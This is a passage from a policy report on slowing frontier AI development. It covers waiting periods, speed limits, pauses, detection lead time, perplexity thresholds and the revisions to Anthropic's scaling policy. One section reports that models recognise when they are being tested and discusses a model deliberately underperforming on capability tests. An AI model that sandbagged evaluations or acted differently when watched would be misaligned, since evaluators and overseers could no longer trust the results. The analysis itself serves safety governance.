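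A waiting period works the same way, with a shorter delay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. In the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future models more capable.

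Amodei wanted a way to draw a line within a wide range of activities. At one end are routine jobs, like writing code to filter data, for which AI companies have used models for years. At the other end is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to pursue and may be possible in the near future.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei calls its voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

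The most specific design for checking a waiting period is in a LessWrong post by annawang, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). Whenever a developer saved a version of a model that it might want to use, it would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

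Training could continue in the meantime. If the wait also blocked training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing and accumulate better algorithms that they could apply all at once later. This design is stricter than Anthropic's because it forbids every internal use except safety testing. It should also be easier to check, since the auditor would not have to decide which of the company's ordinary tasks counted as AI research.

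### What a delay does to a feedback loop

An invented example shows why a fixed delay could matter so much. Suppose that a developer's first research cycle, from one model to the next, takes six months, and that each new model doubles the speed of research. The cycles then take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and however many there are, the total never exceeds a year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

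Real research would run into some other limit before it got through infinitely many cycles, but a great many could still fit into the last few weeks of that year. Now add a waiting period of w months to each cycle. Cycle number n ends after

12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × w months.

The research time still shrinks towards nothing, but the wait stays the same. With a 90-day wait, every cycle takes more than 90 days, so at most four can finish in a year. The table compares this with a 14-day wait and with a compute cap that makes all research three times slower.

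| Months until the end of cycle | No limit | Research three times slower | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 27.0 | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 11.9 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 13.1 | 23.3 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 16.6 | 42.0 |

The cap immediately adds a year to the first cycle. But it only triples the length of each cycle, and later cycles are so short that all of them still fit into three years. The 90-day wait adds only three months to the first cycle and has most of its effect on later ones. A 14-day wait would also prevent a complete runaway, but it would allow around 26 cycles a year.

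*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a LessWrong post by elifland and romeo, draws the same contrast, crediting the cap with an immediate slowdown and the delay with longer-term benefits. If a government can have only one, the post rates caps as similar to delays or slightly better. It rates a combination as best if politics allows it.

The example overstates the effect of waiting periods because it assumes that research stops during the wait. In practice, researchers would continue with the best model already available to them, which would be only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress accelerates. They find that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Even assuming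 for the sake of argument that no progress would happen during the waits, Häggström, a critic who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, had calculated a delay of only 84 days from 14-day waits across six generations of models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reaches similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide distributions. They rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities.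 Since both calculations use the same model of AI progress, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's other research continues in the meantime, and Lifland projects that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If these projections are roughly right, neither the proposed waiting period nor Anthropic's own measures would provide anywhere near an extra year or two. Lifland recommends a longer wait, which would provide more time.

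### A speed limit set by the developer

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that predates the pacing debate by more than a year, proposes limiting progress itself, while the other brakes limit an input or the use of new models. A developer would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI under its current procedures, and commit in its safety policy to going no faster.

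The reasoning is that safety procedures take time. When progress speeds up, a company has to repeat its evaluations more often and get outside approval for important decisions more quickly. Its staff have less time to explore each model and discover dangers that nobody thought to test for. Whistleblowers may not have time to speak up if the company is breaking its own policy.

The notation from earlier in the report gives a simple way to calculate such a limit. A developer that needs time τ to detect a dangerous capability and prepare for it should take at least that long to cross the safety margin, so its speed s should satisfy

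s ≤ (H − T)/τ.

In the earlier invented example, the margin was 20 points and the safeguards took six months, which gives a limit of 10 points a quarter. If the developer tests only once a quarter, it might discover the capability three months late. It would then need nine months in total, which lowers the limit to about 6.7 points a quarter. Faster testing or quicker work on safeguards would raise the limit, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to invest in both.

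A company has to measure its own progress to know whether it is keeping to a limit. Forethought focuses on software progress, meaning improvements that don't come from more computing power. One measure is how much compute the company needs to train a model of a given ability. If that amount halves every year, it falls by a factor of eight in three years. A company that achieves the same reduction in 18 months is progressing twice as fast, and Forethought proposes checking for such a doubling of pace every two months. Controlled trials and staff surveys could help show whether AI caused the speedup.

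Forethought's speed limit is a brake that comes on after an alarm. The alarm is AI doubling the pace of a developer's software progress, or becoming able to do many AI research tasks on its own. Forethought says the developer should then have several protective measures in place, including the speed limit, or else pause. The same calculation would work for a limit that applied all the time, and a company might find it easier to start with one than to introduce it in the middle of an acceleration.

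A public limit would also reassure competitors that the company was not about to pull far ahead, so they would feel less need to rush. But Forethought allows a developer to exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. It also allows the developer to write a new policy with a higher limit. Competitors who know this will be less reassured. Separately, Forethought wants a responsible third party to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Without a check like this, the company alone would set the limit, measure its speed and decide when an exception applied.

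### Stopping all capability work

A temporary stop is the simplest brake to define, and the AI Futures Project listed it first in August for that reason. If the minimum share of compute for customers were 100%, any compute they did not use would have to sit idle. An auditor would not need to classify research projects, because none would run on the company's chips.

Some progress would continue during the stop. Human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might produce training data to use when the stop ended. Safety research that needs compute would also stop unless the rule exempted it. The authors would like an exemption, but it would bring back the problem of telling safety research from capability research.

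They saw the stop as a temporary measure until the government had rules ready under which training could resume, and thought the United States could impose it with essentially no preparation. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away, they said, it might be better to skip the stop and go straight to the compute minimums or the nine-month rule. In the long term they preferred a limit on the estimated risk of catastrophe, but that would take longer to set up.

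In August the team disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin right away. By December, Lifland explained in his response to Amodei, it wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Under this plan, if China proved determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

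## Can a dangerous capability be detected in time?

A threshold commitment doesn't slow development before the alarm sounds, so it works only if development at full speed leaves enough time to notice the danger and prepare for it.

### The lead-time condition

As before, let T be the capability threshold and H the level at which serious harm becomes possible. Let v be the speed at which a developer's best model improves, d the delay before the developer learns that a model has crossed T, and p the time it then needs to put safeguards in place. If development continues, capability reaches H at a time (H − T)/v after the crossing. The safeguards are ready at d + p. They are in time only if

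(H − T)/v ≥ d + p.

The speed limit derived earlier from Forethought's proposal is the same inequality solved for speed.

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose that a developer sets its threshold 7 points below the level it fears, takes two months to notice a crossing, and needs another four to build safeguards. At that rate, the margin lasts six months, which is just enough. If the rate doubles, the margin lasts only three months and the safeguards are three months late.

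| Speed (points a year) | Safety margin (points) | Margin lasts | Safeguards, ready after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 6 months | just in time |
| 28 | 7 | 3 months | 3 months late |
| 28 | 14 | 6 months | just in time |
| 28, slowed to 14 | 7 | 6 months | just in time |

Either doubling the margin or halving the speed restores the condition. A wider margin sets off the alarm earlier, so the developer pays for safeguards on models that may not need them, while a slower pace delays every model, including the harmless ones.

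The index does not measure danger, since a model could gain 7 points by getting better at mathematics without learning anything about pathogens. Nobody knows at what score serious harm becomes possible, or whether a single score could indicate that point. A real commitment would need a separate scale for each danger, and the same arithmetic would apply to each scale.

If a developer halts as soon as it detects the crossing, only the detection delay has to fit inside the margin. In the fast case above, the model gains about 4.7 points in the two months before anyone notices, so it is still short of H when development stops. The developer then waits four months for its safeguards. A threshold commitment can protect people without a pause when the lead-time condition holds. Otherwise, protection depends on the company's willingness to stop. Even an immediate halt comes too late if the detection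 delay alone is longer than the margin lasts.

All of this assumes steady progress. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, the speed on the day of the crossing is a poor guide to the speed a few months later. If the rate of progress doubles halfway through the 7-point margin, the margin lasts 4.5 months instead of six.

Capability also jumps from one model to the next. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later model o3. These are probably points on the Epoch index, in which case the gap is three times the margin in the example. OpenAI released only a few models in between. A developer's last model could easily be below T and its next one above H.

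### How late the alarm sounds

Detection delay has two sources, the wait for the next round of tests and measurement error. A test that scores the model e points too low delays the alarm by e/v, because the model, improving at rate v, has to gain another e points before its score reaches the threshold.

A recent reanalysis of METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives some idea of how large that error could be. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human professionals take, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in them, since some tasks had few successful human attempts and others had none. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human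 times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At that rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. An alarm set at a particular time horizon could therefore sound four months early or late, even if no one made an obvious mistake. The published horizons may also be too low. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, they rose by 28 to 47%, or roughly one to two months of progress.

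These results favor rules based on how fast capabilities grow over rules based on their level. But the doubling time would also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

A bigger problem is that the strongest models outgrow the tests. In the February 2025 talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter, METR's policy director, said that the case for an AI system's safety was then essentially an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing. To make that case properly, a developer has to give the model harder and harder tasks until it fails some of them. Painter thought it was too easy for a company to publish looser, exploratory results and let readers assume the company had found the model's upper limit.

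He also thought that suitable tasks were running out. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that would take a human researcher eight hours, but models already did about as well on them as the humans did in their first two hours. By November 2026, METR had noted the difficulty in the title of its quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

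Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can't distinguish a slight improvement from a huge one, so it could underestimate the model's capability by any amount. Painter suggested basing some thresholds on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much people use a model for a given kind of work. Usage might work for AI research, where a developer can watch its own staff hand over more and more of their tasks. Incident reports are less promising for biological weapons, because the first serious incident could be the catastrophe that the commitment was meant to prevent.

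Models can also recognize that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Noticing a test sometimes seems to change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the same model. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit, readings of the model's internal states connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

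Those audits examine how a model behaves, while a capability threshold depends on what it can do. A threshold commitment could fail if a model recognizes a capability test and deliberately does badly. Neither figure is evidence that this has happened, but cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of test awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without knowing the size of this bias, evaluators can't correct for it and can only treat every result as less certain.

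### How long the safeguards take

The other delay, p, is even harder to estimate. In his work on tripwires, Karnofsky named three kinds of safeguard that would take a lot of preparation: making a model refuse dangerous requests even from determined users, protecting its weights from well-resourced thieves, and keeping it from pursuing power against its developer's wishes. He saw no guarantee that anyone would solve the first problem within any particular time. For the third, he thought it was too early in the science to know how or when a reliable method would exist. A developer can't set a margin wide enough for safeguards that nobody knows how to build, so it would have to respond to those dangers by halting.

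Small companies face a more ordinary version of the difficulty. Painter says that some companies reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. Someone at one of them told him that the recommended security might require the whole team to stop its research and work on security instead.

But a developer can do much of the work before any alarm. Every safeguard already in place when a model reaches T shortens p, and if all of them are in place, only the detection delay matters. Painter had seen companies hire more security and safety staff after writing a threshold policy, because their leaders realized that missing safeguards could one day delay the next model. If this is common, threshold commitments make their own lead-time condition easier to meet.

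### OpenAI's single yardstick

If tests of particular skills wear out, a developer might set its thresholds on a more general measure. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. (The AI search company of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

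In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in an enormous body of writing. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss. A lower loss is better, and a model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its internal code. The table lists the values that KIberblick reports and the typical probability each implies for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

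| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in words |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
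| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but expected to change the field again |

The change near 0.76 was abrupt. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model at about that level, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in an internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen to AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up.

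Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit. Unlike the usual threshold commitment, this one is not tied to a particular dangerous capability. Pachocki can give the measurement at which he expects new abilities to appear, but he does not know which abilities they will be, and he suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet.

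His own data suggest that forecasts would not fill the gap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. In 2023 a developer could have written down 0.76 as a threshold, but could not have explained why it mattered more than 0.80 or what safeguards to prepare. A general milestone for monitoring is a sensible response, since better monitoring should help with many dangers. It would help less when a user asks a closely monitored model for help with a weapon and gets it before anyone reads the log.

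Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure:

- Each company measures perplexity on its own data, so a score from OpenAI does not correspond to the same score from Anthropic or Google.
- Perplexity says nothing about specific tasks. It is useful only to someone who believes that lower values will keep bringing new abilities.
- It misses what happens after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity.
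- Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Near the minimum, a small improvement could correspond to a large gain in ability.

The first weakness is fairly manageable. Each developer could set limits on its own scale, and Mowshowitz argues that the trend among one company's models is what matters most at first. The last weakness is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a safety margin. If the minimum were 0.60, to use invented figures, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If the minimum were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth of it. A developer that doesn't know the minimum therefore can't tell whether a margin of 0.08 is wide or narrow.

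The third weakness probably matters most, because an alarm set on perplexity alone would have missed almost the whole period in which models learned to reason. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity. Apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same pretraining loss, according to Lorica, though their capability scores differ by 22 points. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

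A limit based on loss could make this worse. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Lorica describes two of Anthropic's concerns. Companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

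Perplexity is still useful because it has kept working for years while benchmarks became obsolete, and because it reflects improvements in algorithms that a limit on computing power would not capture. It seems best used as one of several alarms.

### How fast models are crossing the margin

OpenAI's figures are also evidence about v, the speed of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published values for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. METR's headline finding was that loss is now falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025.

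Perplexity would take about two years and nine months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects the next set of surprises, at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. A developer that based its commitment on perplexity and chose its margin in 2025 by looking at the previous three years would have overestimated its lead time by a factor of seven.

The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In that case, the steep rise reflects OpenAI catching up and should flatten when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact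 of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test data is small.

More general measures have not sped up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR's researchers offered in early December. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and this could explain why perplexity breaks from its trend while the Epoch index and METR's own capability index do not. Nothing so far suggests that capability on the Epoch index has risen seven times faster, but if it did, a 7-point margin would last less than four weeks.

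There is better evidence for a doubling. The blogger nostalgebraist describes two on the Epoch index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The second change looks to nostalgebraist more like Anthropic benefiting from the same new training methods a year later, since each company sped up only once. Some people instead attribute it to AI agents helping with AI research. A METR graph cited in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows a trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's models on a related index, about twice the 14 in the example above. At that speed, a 7-point margin lasts just under three months.

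If a single improvement in training methods caused the speed-up, the pace rises once and developers can widen their margins to match. If AI systems are speeding up their own development, the pace will keep rising and any fixed margin will eventually be too narrow. The evidence does not show which is happening. But two leading companies have already doubled their pace within two years, at different times and possibly for different reasons, so a developer choosing a margin now would be unwise to assume a pace of 14 points a year.

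### Will anyone respond?

Even a timely alarm achieves little if people explain it away, as Yudkowsky predicted they would in his 2017 essay on fire alarms. He argued that no event short of the arrival of powerful AI would make it socially acceptable to be alarmed, because until then respectable people could still say that the danger was decades away.

Yudkowsky did not expect experts to notice in time either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also recalled asking a panel of AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. They had been comfortable saying that human-level AI was far away, but they met this question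 with silence and then gave a few tentative answers.

A threshold commitment avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive. But anyone who sets a safety margin has to name a level of ability and be confident that models won't get from there to serious harm before the safeguards are ready, which is very like answering Yudkowsky's question to the panel.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the metaphor gives too much weight to one decisive signal. She doubted that embarrassment was the main thing holding people back, or that real fire alarms work mainly by removing it. An alarm also gives people evidence of a fire and makes it unpleasant to stay in the building. People have dealt with many dangers that had no alarm by investigating them, arguing about them and gradually changing their minds. She thought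 those who worry about AI should look for ways to help a group start acting, whether or not an alarm ever comes.

Events in 2026 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Once well over a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, concern about AI was plainly respectable. But the signatories asked only for the tools for a slowdown, so the harder problem may be turning shared concern into a decision that requires sacrifice. Threshold commitments are meant to solve that problem by having the company make the decision in advance.

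Advocates of retroactive if-then commitments argue that the gap remains open, because models have passed the thresholds people would once have set and development continues. They deliberately count near misses. If a result is ambiguous enough to argue about, the model looks potentially dangerous, and they consider that sufficient reason to pause.

This is weak evidence that commitments fail. No company made the imagined promises, and it is easy to choose conditions in hindsight that models have since met. Companies did respond to some thresholds that they had written down. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI publicly reported signs in 2026 that a model might be reaching its Critical level. The charge is stronger as a warning. If each new ability looks ordinary by the time a model has it, the people who can revise a threshold will always have a plausible reason to raise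 it.

There are two main replies to all these difficulties. One is to set wide margins. The other is to act when nobody can rule the danger out, without waiting for proof that it exists. They turn out to be nearly the same. Suppose that a test gives a model a score of ĉ, and the true capability could be as much as e points higher. A developer that waits for proof responds when the score reaches the threshold. One that responds whenever it can't rule out a crossing does so when

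ĉ + e ≥ T, or equivalently ĉ ≥ T − e.

The second developer in effect lowers its threshold by e, which widens its margin by e and cancels the delay that a low reading would have caused. If its tests might read 4 points too low, it acts at a score 4 points lower. It also has a reason to pay for better tests, because a smaller e lets it continue longer before it has to act.

The drawback is more false alarms, which become more common as the tests become less informative. When models get top marks on everything, e has no limit and the alarm never stops. A company can tolerate a constant alarm if the response is misuse filters and better security, as Anthropic's was when it could no longer show that the risk was low. A halt is much harder to tolerate. The retroactive proposal would have companies pause at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are warranted and developers have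 fully implemented them. Researchers could take years to agree, and the pause would continue throughout.

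## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the policy's text eight times and dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. Four months later, it nevertheless postponed training its next model.

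### What the company promised in 2023

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic rated its models at the time ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model.

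Each level required containment measures, mostly security for the weights, before Anthropic trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used the model, including the company's own staff. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these procedures. Scaling included better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so the company could not get around a pause by training more efficiently on the same chips.

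A set of warning tests would trigger the response. Anthropic designed them so that a model would pass them slightly before it became dangerous. What happened next depended on how prepared the company was and how far the model had got:

- If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
- If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate how dangerous the model was.
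- If the tests turned out to have been too cautious, it would write new ones, revise the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

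Anthropic had two ways out of the promise. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. The company could also imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

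### The alarm of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was at version 2.2 by the time an alarm went off. It required the company to argue that each significantly stronger model was still far enough below the thresholds. To do so, Anthropic had to identify the most likely threats, show with tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that skilled testers could not draw those skills out even with the safety training removed, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If the argument failed, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This is the cautious rule from the previous section, which is to respond at a score of T − e instead of T.

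In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make that argument about biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They included classifiers, smaller AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and security meant to stop thieves without state backing. In its policy, Anthropic expected security at this level to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of employees. Anthropic never established that the model had the dangerous capability, partly because more powerful models were available before the laboratory studies finished.

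Anthropic did not have to stop anything, because the safeguards were ready. Had they been late, it would first have tried interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or having a weaker model handle certain subjects. Only if those failed would it have withdrawn the model or deleted the weights. It would also have paused the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely. By 2025, a pause was the last in a series of responses, most of them much less disruptive.

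This threshold commitment worked as its designers intended. Doubt alone set off the alarm, and the promised response followed. The company had the safeguards ready because its staff had known for well over a year roughly what they would need. In the lead-time condition, p was close to zero. Anthropic later called the burden on its operations reasonable, so the episode can't show whether the company would have accepted a very burdensome response.

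Anthropic had also eased the requirements along the way. In October 2024 it turned the threshold for autonomous capabilities into a "checkpoint", so that reaching it led to more testing instead of automatically requiring ASL-3. It said the capabilities did not warrant such strict safeguards. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Both explanations may be correct, but the changes also brought the requirements closer to what the company could already do.

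### What version 3.0 removed

The next thresholds were going to be harder. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. A model that crossed that threshold would have needed only ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks of misalignment were under control. The thresholds above it required ASL-4 security, able to stop state-level attackers, which Anthropic did not have.

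Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Until then, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new version recommends measures for the whole industry at each threshold, but says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and lists Anthropic's own plans separately.

| Danger | Required of Anthropic in 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in 2026 | Recommended to the industry in 2026 |
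|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams develop such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | ASL-3 safeguards extended to more uses, and advice to policymakers | Security that would probably stop well-resourced attackers |
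| Dramatically accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Experimental security projects, full records of AI development, alignment checks | A strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not steal or misuse the model |

The company also reworded some of these thresholds, so the rows do not match exactly. Little changed for the danger Anthropic had already dealt with, but for the other two, the demanding requirement moved from the company to the industry.

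Two kinds of publication replaced the old obligations. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. The company says the goals are not hard commitments, though it will try not to lower one just because it is failing to meet it. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, estimate how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

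The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Anthropic rejected that kind of argument in 2023 but now has a procedure for using it.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained its risks, Anthropic will delay until it has matched them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. Amodei's November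 essay describes the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic would seldom have much of a lead.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and had particular trouble defining the threshold for automated research. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In version 3.4, it added that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count either, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

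The threshold is high. If progress would normally be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, crossing the threshold requires something like an 81-fold increase. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation explains much of the change, so the recent doubling in its own pace would not be enough by itself. Both revisions rule out readings under which the alarm would have sounded sooner, though the company presents them as closer to what it had always meant.

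The other changes mostly concern oversight. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also guaranteed a full copy to fewer staff, at least 200 people instead of everyone with regular clearance. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. By July the text said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

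The August Risk Report illustrates how this works. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one. It did not plan to release that model, but it was not slowing development broadly. Readers learned more than they would have from an announcement that a model was above or below a threshold, but the higher estimate did not oblige Anthropic to take any particular action.

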